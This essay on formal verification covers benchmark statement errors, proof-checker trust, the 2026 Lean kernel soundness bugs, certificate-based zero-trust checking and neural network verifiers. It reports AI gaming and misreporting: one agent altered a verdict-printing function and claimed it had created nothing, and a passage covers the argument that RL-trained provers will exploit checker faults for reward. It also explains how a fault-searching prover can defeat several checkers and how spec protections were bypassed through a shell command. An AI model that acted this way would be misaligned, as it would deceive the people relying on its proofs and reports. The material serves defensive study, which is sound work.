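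An audit of mathematical benchmarks shows how often such statements are wrong. Developers of AI provers test them on collections of problems, each stated in both ordinary mathematical language and Lean. Since Lean checks every solution, people tend to assume that the scores are reliable. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examined five widely used collections: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. They wrote programs that search the Lean statements for known hazards and ran them on 13 released versions, with 10,318 problems in total.

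The programs produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, which may be harmless. Mechanical checks confirmed a serious defect for 398 findings, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem or a set of contradictory assumptions. Of these 398, 208 come from one collection, ProverBench, where 199 findings concern axioms. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a prover can "solve" such a problem by citing the axiom. The totals are not error rates, because several of the 13 versions contain the same problems and one statement can trigger several findings.

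Many of the warnings concern arithmetic. Lean's library gives every subtraction, division and square root a value, even where mathematicians leave the result undefined. Among the natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0. Dividing 2 by 0 also gives 0, as does the square root of −1. These conventions are consistent, and experienced users know them, but they can change what a statement means without causing an error message.

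The same convention could make a safety proof worthless. Suppose an engineer formalises the warehouse robot in Lean, with distances as natural numbers of millimetres, and requires that the distance to an object minus the stopping distance never be less than 0. If the object is 1,000 mm away and the stopping distance is 1,700 mm, Lean computes the difference as 0 rather than −700. Because the result can never be negative, every program meets the requirement, including one that never brakes.

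Some errors in the benchmarks make a problem too easy. A statement in CombiBench described the shortest period of a repeating sequence by saying that no smaller number is a period. This includes 0, which is a period of every sequence because shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged. No sequence could satisfy the assumption, so the theorem was vacuously true. A similar error outside the five collections let the AI prover Aristotle solve Problem 124 from a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended, and people noticed the mistake only when they saw how trivial the proof was.

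Other errors make a problem impossible. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements by hand and gave both versions to two AI provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. In ProofNet, by contrast, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. A benchmark can contain both kinds of error, and their effects on the total score then partly cancel out.

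Automatic searches find only the faults they are programmed to find. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore also asked language models whether each Lean statement matched the original problem, using 92 problems whose errors people had already identified. GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. The researchers recommend using such models to prioritize what human reviewers check, and leaving the final decision to the reviewers.

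Human reviewers make mistakes too, and the audit itself seems to contain one. An exercise in ProofNet asks for a proof about linear maps on a finite-dimensional vector space, and the Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this condition essential to the result. But the conclusion also holds in infinite dimensions if one accepts the axiom of choice, as Lean's mathematical library does, so the Lean statement is more general than the exercise and still true. Someone who knew this could have quickly corrected the audit, which is a good reason to show formal statements to more than one reader.

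Reviewers also need a way to test a statement, because a wrong one can look natural. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) includes the instructions its compilers gave to an AI system that compared each Lean statement with the published paper. The compilers asked the system to look for subtle errors in the theorem and the definitions behind it, and suggested trying special cases of the definitions and proving or disproving special cases of the theorem. A reviewer could test the warehouse requirement in the same way with a single case. An object 1,000 mm from a robot that needs 1,700 mm to stop should violate the requirement, but it does not violate the Lean version.

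## What makes a proof checker independent enough to trust?

People who trust a proof assistant instead of reading the proof still face Harvey Abramson's question of who verifies the verifier. A proof assistant is a program, and it may contain a soundness bug, which would let it accept a proof of something false. A second program can check the first, but it may have faults of its own, and so may whatever checks the second. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, concludes that further checks raise the probability that a proof is correct, but never to 100%, and that the chain typically ends with a single human being, whose reasoning nobody can verify. A checker that verifies itself doesn't solve the problem, because a fault could cause it to declare itself correct.

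The conclusion is true, but it applies equally to every proof, including a proof that insertion sort is correct. When Yampolskiy calls artificial intelligence "unverifiable", his argument supports only the weaker claim that nobody can verify it with complete certainty, which is also true of a pocket calculator. He allows that repeated checking should be able to give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for", so the practical problem is to decide which checks are worth doing.

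For people who use proof assistants honestly, the regress has mattered little. When Schmalz (2012) asked on Isabelle's mailing list whether any theorem prover gave stronger guarantees, Paulson replied that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoiled by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties. Someone trying to prove a true theorem is unlikely to trigger a fault in the checker by accident. But if training rewards an AI prover whenever the checker accepts, exploiting a fault earns the same reward as finding a real proof.

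### Why nobody has to trust the prover

If somebody claims that 8,633 is not a prime number, we can test the claim by dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on until we reach 89, the 24th prime and the first that works. But if the person also supplies the factors 89 and 97, a single multiplication confirms the claim, whether the factors came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a faulty program. The factors are a certificate, which is a record that a simpler program can check without repeating the search.

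A formal proof can serve as a certificate too. The de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, requires a proof assistant to write out each proof in full, in a form that a small separate program can check. A sceptic can then read that program or write another one. The software that searches for the proof doesn't need to be small or reliable, because a bad proof should fail the check.

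Most proof assistants contain a small program of this kind, the kernel, which alone decides whether to accept a proof. (It is unrelated to an operating system kernel such as seL4.) Isabelle follows a slightly different approach, LCF, which Robin Milner pioneered. *Computational Logic* (Paulson, 2017) explains that users of an LCF system can write their own code to construct proofs without compromising correctness. The programming language treats "theorem" as a special type of data, and only the kernel's functions, which apply the basic rules of inference, can produce data of that type. A user's search routine may call these functions in any order. Since the kernel checks each step as it happens, the system doesn't need to store the proof, but nobody else can recheck the proof later unless the system also writes it out.

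Certificates are also useful for solvers, programs that look for values that make a formula true. If a solver finds such values, anybody can substitute them and see. If it answers "unsatisfiable", meaning that there are none, there is nothing to inspect. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example of a certificate that fills the gap. Two statements, x and y, have to meet four conditions:

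1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate adds two lines, each with a list of the earlier lines that justify it:

5. x (from 1 and 2)
6. contradiction (from 5, 3 and 4)

To check line 5, suppose that x is false. Then line 1 requires y to be true, which makes line 2 false. To check line 6, take x as true from line 5. Then line 3 requires y to be true, which makes line 4 false. Because each line names what it depends on, the checker never has to search. This keeps it simple enough for people to prove the checker itself correct, although real certificates can run to gigabytes. (Certificates exist for some claims about neural networks as well.)

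Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, applies the idea to programs from untrusted suppliers. The supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys the recipient's safety policy, for example that it never reads memory outside its own area. The recipient's computer checks every step of the proof before it runs the program. If somebody tampers with the program on the way, the computer rejects it unless the proof is still valid for the altered program, in which case that program also obeys the policy. The proof covers only the safety policy, so a program that does nothing can also pass the check.

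A valid certificate may still be about the wrong problem. The solver Sundance ignored commands to withdraw an assumption. Philipp gave it a problem whose only contradiction involved a withdrawn assumption. Sundance reported "unsatisfiable" and supplied a valid proof, but of a different problem in which the assumption was still in force. A checker therefore has to read the original problem itself, and it can make mistakes in doing so. The proof checker drat-trim reads numbers that begin with a zero as base 8, so it reads −010 as −8. Given a problem in which statement 8 is true and statement 10 is false, with the 10 written as 010, it found a contradiction where there was none. Altogether, Philipp found soundness faults in three proof checkers and five solvers.

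### Faults that two checkers share

People who distrust one checker can check the same proof with a second. Slides from Lean (2026) list several alternatives to Lean's official C++ kernel, including nanoda and nanobruijn, both written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself.

Suppose that two checkers each wrongly accept one in 1,000 of the false proofs submitted. If their faults are independent, one checker's acceptance of a false proof does not change the chance that the other will accept it. Both then accept 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 of the false proofs, or one in a million.

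Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's errors come from faults that both have:

accepted through shared faults: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001

accepted through separate faults: 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.00000081

The total is about one in 10,000, roughly a hundred times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the first line. A third checker with the same shared faults would cut the second line to less than one in a billion but leave the first unchanged. So confidence keeps rising towards certainty, as Yampolskiy describes, only if the checkers differ enough. Here, adding more such checkers can't bring the error rate below about one in 10,000.

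Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or circumstance defeats several supposedly independent safeguards. Two proof checkers can share a fault because one is a translation of the other, both call the same library, or their programmers misread the same description of the logic. Writing the second checker in another programming language may remove the shared library, but it won't correct the misreading.

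These rates apply only if false proofs arise by accident. A prover that searches for faults can keep trying. If one false proof in 10,000 gets past both checkers, a prover making 10,000 random attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and an informed search would need far fewer attempts. If the checkers have different faults, the prover can look for one proof that exploits both. The one-in-a-million figure offers no protection against such a search, because it measures how rarely two faults coincide by accident.

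Such a prover can defeat the checkers only if every one of them contains a fault that its search can find. Suppose each checker has a one-half chance of containing such a fault, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is then a quarter for two checkers and an eighth for three. The real risk is somewhat lower, because the faults must also work together in a single proof. An extra checker still helps, but it halves the risk instead of dividing it by 1,000.

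### The faults of 2026

According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean's kernel during the release history of Lean 3. For Lean 4, the developers extended the kernel to make it faster and introduced some soundness bugs. The additions included arithmetic with very large numbers, projections (which take one component out of a structured value), and nested inductive types (which contain themselves inside another type). An example of a nested inductive type is a tree in which every node holds a list of smaller trees. All three additions contributed to the faults of 2026.

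Lean's developers repaired several of these faults in July and August. The release notes for Lean 4.32.1, dated 22 July, describe a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A malicious program could exploit the bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to get an invalid proof accepted. For proofs that may have been written to deceive, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which this bug did not affect.

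Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the disproof.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the failure in a postmortem quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of falsehood, from which every other statement follows, and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later. The disproof contained an expression that the official kernel and nanoda both accepted, because of two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check the types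 of certain arguments in definitions with nested inductive types. The other checker, nanoda, did check them, but it failed to verify the name of a type in a projection.

The nanoda fault was already public by then. Jeremy Chen had reported it, and the current version, which had fixed it, would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. If it had, it needed to find only one new fault. A published fault endangers anyone who hasn't updated, so the notes for Lean 4.32.2 urge users who may face malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. They also warn that comparator could not stop this bug. lean4lean would not have stopped it either, because its treatment of inductive types is ported from the official kernel and has the same omission.

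Paulson says in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic, that he is not gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and may find another tomorrow. Mathematicians had a strong reason to doubt Kumar's result because the conjecture was famous. A false proof that a warehouse robot's controller meets its specification would not raise such suspicion, because people expect that theorem to be true.

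The July disproof needed a separate fault in each checker, but in August the developers repaired a fault that both checkers shared. According to the notes for Lean 4.33.1, released on 21 August, when the kernel tested whether a term is a proposition, it sometimes returned "no" instead of rejecting the term as ill-formed. A false proof could exploit this, and nanoda accepted the proof too. The table lists this fault with others that the developers repaired that summer.

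| Release | What was wrong | What would have exposed a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | a missing check for stray variables in certain definitions | comparator |
| 28 July | a missing check on arguments in nested inductive types | the current version of nanoda |
| 21 August | a faulty test for whether a term is a proposition | probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| 21 August | stored results made some later answers depend on the order of the questions | nanoda |
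| 21 August | a counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | nanoda |
| 21 August | errors in old versions of a library for large numbers | any checker that does not use the library |

Neither alternative checker is more independent than the other in every respect. nanoda had the same fault in its test for propositions, but it doesn't use Lean's runtime, in which kirancodes.me had already found a different memory fault while attacking lean-zip. lean4lean seems to have avoided the fault in that test, but it copied the one about nested types, and it presumably depends on the runtime too because it is itself a Lean program. Users learn more from a list of what two checkers share than from a count of checkers. The notes for a later version of Lean distinguish bugs that work only inside the kernel's own process from those that survive when Lean exports the proof to a file. Comparator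 needs an external checker such as nanoda to protect against the second group.

AI models helped people find many of these faults. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find the one involving stored results, and an OpenAI agent then used it to produce two different false proofs. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a wager on whether AI models will exploit Lean in this way during training. Max, who bets that they will, argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, consistently produces models that cheat. He adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported by looking for them. If some turned up during training, that would be close to what he predicts, but his bet is not evidence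 that any did.

Users may also rely on more than the kernel without realising it. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean 4.33.1 putting its usual check marks next to a tiny, nonsensical proof of the theorem, whose real proof is very long. The fault was in a function that extracts part of a text, not in the kernel, and every stable version up to then had it. Some serious projects choose to rely on other parts of Lean. Philipp notes that part of the checking in a verification of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, depends on Lean's compiler.

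### Zero-trust verification

Relying on a program verifier can mean trusting far more code than a kernel. Verus, which verifies Rust programs, translates each program and its specification into formulas and accepts the program if the solver z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every formula. Its users therefore have to trust both the translation and z3, in which researchers have found dozens of soundness bugs. Philipp, who works for the German company secunet, tried to remove as much of this need for trust as he could. He had AI agents, nearly all running Claude Opus 5.5, write all the code and proofs. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but no person reviewed the code or proofs.

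The agents changed z3 so that it writes a certificate whenever it returns "unsatisfiable", and made a similar change to clingo, a solver for logic programs. They then built two checkers for nearly every certificate format. Isabelle generates the first from definitions that the agents proved sound. The second is a faster Rust program that Verus verifies. Separate agents wrote the two checkers, and a false certificate must pass both to be accepted.

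Verus relies on z3 to verify the Rust checkers, which are supposed to make trust in z3 unnecessary. The Isabelle checkers avoid this circularity because they were proved sound without Verus or z3. The agents collected every answer z3 gave while Verus was verifying the Rust checkers and ran the certificate checks on each one. The checks succeeded for all 3,726 queries from 20 programs, including the three Rust checkers, and took about as long as Verus had taken to verify the programs. The other 17 programs were small examples, some from a tutorial by Philipp and the rest written by an agent, so this result doesn't predict how the system would do on other people's code.

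Even a correct "unsatisfiable" result is useless if Verus generated the wrong query. The agents therefore also wrote a validator for the last step of Verus's translation, based on a formal description of one of its internal languages. Before anyone relied on this description, it went through six independent reviews and failed four of them, although the validator had reported full success every time. In the fourth review, the reviewer constructed a file that two trusted programs read differently, and the system certified a false result. The agents fixed this, then compared how the two programs read two million generated or altered inputs and found no other disagreement.

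Other checks exposed similar overconfidence. When a reviewer inserted 18 faults into a program that reads queries about fixed-width numbers, the agents' tests missed 15. Three of the missed faults could have let a false result through, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". In another test, swapping two exit commands made a checker print "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate, yet Verus still verified the checker. The proof covered the checker's decision but not the message it printed. The agents later extended the proof to cover the choice of message.

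Philipp first asked agents to carry out attacks of their own, but their safety training mostly made them refuse. One did alter the function that prints the verdict, and reported that it had created nothing. He then tested the defences with a catalogue of deliberate attacks. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the attacks revealed six gaps in the surrounding tools and procedures. For instance, one tool prevented agents from editing an approved specification in the usual way but not through a shell command, and tests that checked nothing still counted as passes. After repairs, the defences stopped every attack in the catalogue. This is only moderately reassuring, because the agents made the repairs with those attacks in mind.

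The trust manifest is a published list of what people still have to trust. It includes Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, the programs that read the input files, the code that prints the verdicts and the tools that protect the specifications. It also includes the earlier stages of Verus's translation, which have three known soundness bugs in the version Philipp used. If a program triggers one of these bugs, the result can be a certified proof of something false, because z3's answer is correct for a query that does not match the program. The Rust checkers do not use the constructs that trigger these bugs, but another program might.

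The specifications are also on the list. The specification for the checker of certificates like the one about x and y requires only that the checker never accept a false certificate. A checker that rejected everything would comply, as would one that secretly copied its input somewhere else. Agents wrote these specifications too. People can review them but cannot prove that they are adequate.

Philipp concedes that separate agents do not make independent errors when nearly all of them are copies of the same model. Two copies can misread a standard in the same way, and so may a third that reviews their work. The agents that wrote the Rust checkers also worked from the Isabelle definitions, so they could reproduce a mistake in those definitions. The risk is limited for the proofs, because Isabelle's kernel checks one set and Verus's solver checks the other. The specifications, the reviews and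 the programs that read the input have no similar protection. Philipp suggests using a second family of models for one member of each pair, for much the same reason that safety engineers bring in assessors from outside the project.

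## What happens to the two checks when a component is learned from data?

Isabelle, Verus and Lean can check a program only against a specification that somebody has written. Engineers often cannot write a specification for a component they train on examples.

Suppose the warehouse's engineers respond to the forklift-tine accident by adding a camera and a neural network that reports whether anyone or anything is in the robot's path. A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The engineers collect images, label each one "blocked" or "clear", and run a training program that adjusts the weights until the network's outputs mostly match the labels, rather than choosing the weights by hand.

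### No specification to refine

Nobody has a rule that settles which arrays of pixel values show a person. That is the real obstacle, rather than the number of possible images, which is about 10⁷³⁹⁸ even for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers from 0 to 255). A sorting routine accepts infinitely many lists, but two short conditions settle the correct output for each of them. "Report a person whenever one is in view" breaks Jackson and Zave's first rule, because the network receives only pixels. A life-size poster of a person might even produce the same array as a real person.

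Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) ask in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. They consider such specifications hard to write, and perhaps impossible for some tasks. A set of labeled images can't serve as the specification, because the labels give the right answer only for the images in the set.

Engineers can still prove that the program computes the sums and products that the weights prescribe. This is an implementation check in which the specification S is the function that the weights define. But the requirements check then needs the premise that this function outputs "blocked" whenever a person is in the path, in any posture, clothing and light. Nobody can deduce that from a list of weights, so the difficulty has moved from the implementation check to the requirements check.

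### Robustness as a substitute

Researchers usually verify robustness instead. A network is robust at a given image if it gives the same answer for every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by no more than a small amount ε. This property is precise, and it matters because changes too small for people to notice can make a network misclassify an image.

But a network that labels every image "clear" is perfectly robust, so researchers also report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved it robust. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes figures for six image classifiers that Kaulen trained to be provably robust. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, one classifier labelled 83.5% of the test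 images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 66.0% when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, labelled 57.2% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

The verifier's limits also affect these figures. A wider network had higher ordinary accuracy than the narrower one, at 85.4%, but lower certified accuracy, at 60.3%. However, the verifier timed out after 1,000 seconds on 14.3% of the images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one. The wider network could therefore be right and robust on 60.3% to 74.6% of the images, and the narrower one on 66.0% to 72.6%, so these results don't show which network is better on this measure.

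Even complete certainty about the test images would not cover the images the robot will see in the warehouse. Small changes to each pixel also don't resemble the changes that occur there. If a person moves half a pace to the side, many pixels change by far more than 8 steps. One of the competition's problem sets, MetaRoom, describes changes in physical terms, as movements of the camera. Its example limits are a movement of 0.01 mm and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, but the warehouse robot travels 20,000 times that distance between two scanner readings.

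### How a verifier bounds a network

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

ReLU, a common choice for the fixed function in each neuron, returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the engineers need a proof that y never exceeds 1.5.

Interval arithmetic replaces every quantity with its lowest and highest possible values. Here a − b lies between −1 and 1, and so does b − a. Each ReLU therefore lies between 0 and 1, and y between 0 and 2. The bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. In fact y cannot reach 2, because a − b and b − a cannot both be 1, but interval arithmetic bounds each term separately.

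Splitting into cases gives the true bound:

- If a ≥ b, the second ReLU is 0, so y = a − b, which is at most 1.
- If a < b, the first ReLU is 0, so y = b − a, which is also at most 1.

Linear bound propagation can sometimes avoid the split. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel because the method keeps each bound as a formula in a and b instead of reducing it to two numbers. In larger networks the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up, so the verifier has to split after all.

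Each neuron whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of cases. With 300 such neurons there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers therefore use branch and bound. They compute bounds first, split on one neuron only if the bounds don't settle the question, and then repeat the process on each half. Many neurons have inputs that never change sign in the region of interest, and a good bound can settle very many cases at once.

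This is not guaranteed to work quickly, because networks can encode logic puzzles. If x and y are each 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x − y) is 0 when "x or y" is true and 1 when it is false. A network can add up one such term for each condition in a list like Philipp's four, so that its output can be 0 only if all the conditions can be true together. (Other neurons have to rule out fractions such as x = ½.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every puzzle of this kind, and nobody has found a method that is fast on all of them. The difficulty also depends on how a network is built, not just on what it computes. A program called Relusplitter rewrites networks into equivalent ones on which the same property is harder to prove.

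When there are few inputs, a verifier can split their ranges instead. Halving the ranges of a and b gives four squares, and plain interval arithmetic proves that y is at most 1 on each. Halving the ranges of five inputs gives 32 pieces, but doing the same for the 3,072 inputs of a small image gives 2³⁰⁷².

### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities and postpones case splits for as long as possible. They tried it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a relative of ACAS X that advises unmanned aircraft on turns instead of climbs and descents. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns five scores, one for "clear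 of conflict" and the others for weak and strong turns to each side, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

The researchers wrote ten properties. One is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. Checking a property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

The same networks are now an easy exercise. In the July 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues paired the first four properties with all 45 networks and each of the other six with one network, which makes 186 problems, and allowed 116 seconds for each. Three tools solved every problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47. (Like the counterexamples to the ACAS X table, some of these may show only that a property was too strict.)

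Eleven teams entered, up from the eight reported a year earlier in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table gives its results on four of the problem sets.

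| Problem set | Inputs that vary | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| distance to a car in generated images | 5 | 500,000–68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| robustness on CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The α,β-CROWN team had removed the problems that a basic method could solve, so the success rate in the last row is not typical. Another set has 60 problems about Kaulen's six classifiers. In earlier runs, α,β-CROWN had needed more than 100 seconds for 18 of these problems and timed out on another 18 after 1,000 seconds. In the competition, it solved 38 of the 60.

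### Numbers with meanings, and pixels without

The engineers could write properties for ACAS Xu because each input is a physical quantity. "Close, straight ahead and approaching" translates into ranges for distance, direction and heading, whereas a pixel has no such meaning on its own. ACAS Xu also takes as input what a camera network would have to output, since other equipment has already found the intruder and measured its distance. The properties assume those measurements are correct.

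These properties are also much weaker than the ACAS X theorem, whose conclusion is that no near mid-air collision occurs. For example, a network that always advised a hard left turn would satisfy the property about the approaching intruder.

The third row of the table comes from an attempt to give a camera network meaningful inputs. Feiyang Cai and two colleagues trained one network to generate pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance and another to estimate the distance from the picture, then joined the two. The combined network's inputs are the distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, so an engineer can require the estimate to stay close to the true distance. α,β-CROWN refuted 12 of the 21 properties. But a proof covers only pictures that the first network can generate. It doesn't show whether they resemble what a real camera records, which is Smith's question about models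 and the world.

### When the verifier is wrong

Many verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round. In a common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes to 16,777,216. Suppose a network takes an input a between 0 and 1, adds 16,777,216 and subtracts it again, and the robot brakes if the result is at least 0.5. Over the real numbers the result is a, so a verifier could prove that the robot brakes whenever a is at least 0.5. But in 32-bit arithmetic the result is always 0, so the robot would never brake.

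Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, but Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that the problem also occurs in trained networks. They systematically searched for inputs at which a verifier had declared a trained network robust but the network, as run on the computer, was not. They also constructed networks that caused another kind of verifier to give wrong results. In the reference model's terms, these verifiers assumed the wrong M.

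The competition's organisers have to allow for rounding when they judge counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that violated a constraint within a small tolerance, so two opposite answers could both be correct, because one tool might prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed version. In 2026 they ran each proposed input on a fixed version of a reference program. If the input broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that proposed it received its points, but the result did not count against tools that had claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program rounds too, so the verdict on a borderline input may not hold for a robot that runs the network with a different program or hardware.

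Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results from the tool NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and 1 from α,β-CROWN. Agate had 955, mostly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they are not counts of false proofs. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second overall with no incorrect results.

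An incorrect claim of proof is normally detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. The tools are not very independent, since SuperSimple calls a library from the α,β-CROWN project and several others use the same bounding techniques. One entrant, SobolBox, samples the network, searches for extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if none of them breaks it. This is not a proof, and the tool's developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

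Two of the problem sets test the verifiers themselves. Edoardo Manino's set encodes 50 logic puzzles that have a solution and 50 that have none, so the right answers are known in advance. SoundnessBench has 60 problems. Some have counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search, which changes an input step by step to bring the output closer to a violation. A tool that reports a proof for a problem with a hidden counterexample must be wrong, even if every other tool agrees with it.

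Certificates would expose false proofs more directly. For the small network above, a certificate could list the two cases and the inequalities to add in each. In the case a ≥ b, adding a ≤ 1 and −b ≤ 0 gives a − b ≤ 1. A separate checker only needs to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the sums are right. It can do this with exact fractions. Several research groups have built verifiers that produce certificates, but the competition still accepts claims of proof without them. Ladner and colleagues call requiring certificates a longer-term goal. Even then, a certificate about real numbers would not reveal a rounding error in the robot's arithmetic.

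### Specifying the whole system

Seshia and colleagues propose to work around the network's missing specification by specifying the whole system, or a part of it large enough to specify. For example, they would require an autonomous vehicle to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves, which can be stated without mentioning pixels or networks. They would still like a "likely specification" for the network, inferred from examples of its behaviour, but only as an aid to testing.

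Their programme has four other parts. The first is to identify assumptions about the surroundings that are enough to guarantee the requirement and that the system can monitor while it runs. The second is to replace the network with a simpler description that existing tools can handle, and to carry its uncertainty through to the rest of the model. The third is to use formal methods to generate realistic test and training data, and the fourth is to build verification into the design process, including training. They describe this as a starting point and warn that a component that goes on learning needs repeated verification.

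Moving the requirement to the level of the vehicle makes it possible to state, but proving it still requires a premise about what the network detects.

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who works on verification, doubts that such a premise can ever be more than an empirical claim. In *Testing System Intelligence* (2023), he accepts that one could in theory extract a mathematical model from a simple network, but considers this out of reach in practice, leaving only tests. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), he says more firmly that the behavioural properties of AI "can only be refuted", since tests can reveal faults but not prove their absence. He adds that testers cannot assume a system that handles hard cases will also handle easier ones. In experiments, automated driving systems that succeeded in a difficult scene did not always succeed after the testers removed some of the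 surrounding vehicles.

This claim is too strong if it covers all networks. The 139 proofs about ACAS Xu establish behavioural properties for every input in the stated ranges. Sifakis himself distinguishes technical systems, for which a mathematical rule can define the correct outputs, from systems that work on images or language and need interpretation. His conclusion holds for the second group, though mainly because those systems lack a specification, which a faster verifier would not supply.

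*Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) proposes keeping learned components out of the decisions where possible. It argues that conventional models cannot handle the complexity of perception, while a single network from camera to steering wheel offers no basis for trust. In the paper's hybrid design, networks interpret the sensor data, and conventional software uses the result to choose goals and plan movements. Engineers can then verify the conventional software on the assumption that the networks are correct. Sifakis and Harel call this "relative verification" and consider it the best kind available from a purist's standpoint. They concede that somebody must first define what it means for a network to be correct, presumably in terms of probabilities.

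### What a contract can recover

A contract for a component works like the precondition and postcondition of a routine. For the warehouse camera, it might assume that the lights are on and the lens is clean, and guarantee that the network reports any person or object in the path before the robot comes within 1.5 m of it, the distance it needs to stop. If C stands for this contract, the requirements check becomes

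W, S, C ⊨ R

where S now covers only the conventional software. Engineers can prove this in the ordinary way, and the proof shows exactly what they need from the network. It need not tell a person from a pallet, for example. False alarms don't endanger anyone either, although a network that reports an obstacle in every image would satisfy C and prevent all deliveries.

The contract can also allow the network to miss an object in some images. Suppose the camera can recognise an object from 3.5 m and takes ten images a second. At 2 m/s the robot receives at least ten images of a stationary object before it is too late to brake, and one correct report is enough. If the network missed the object in 5% of images, independently each time, it would miss it in all ten about once in ten trillion approaches. But the ten images are nearly alike, so the misses may not be independent. If one object in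 1,000 is of a kind that the network never recognises, such as dark tines against a dark shelf, the robot will fail to stop for about one object in 1,000. Engineers therefore have to test C on many different objects rather than on many images of the same few.

Retraining the network may change every weight, so old results about its behaviour may no longer apply. Only the evidence for C has to be gathered again, because the proof that R follows from C still holds, much as the proof about insertion sort still holds when "insert" is replaced by a faster version.

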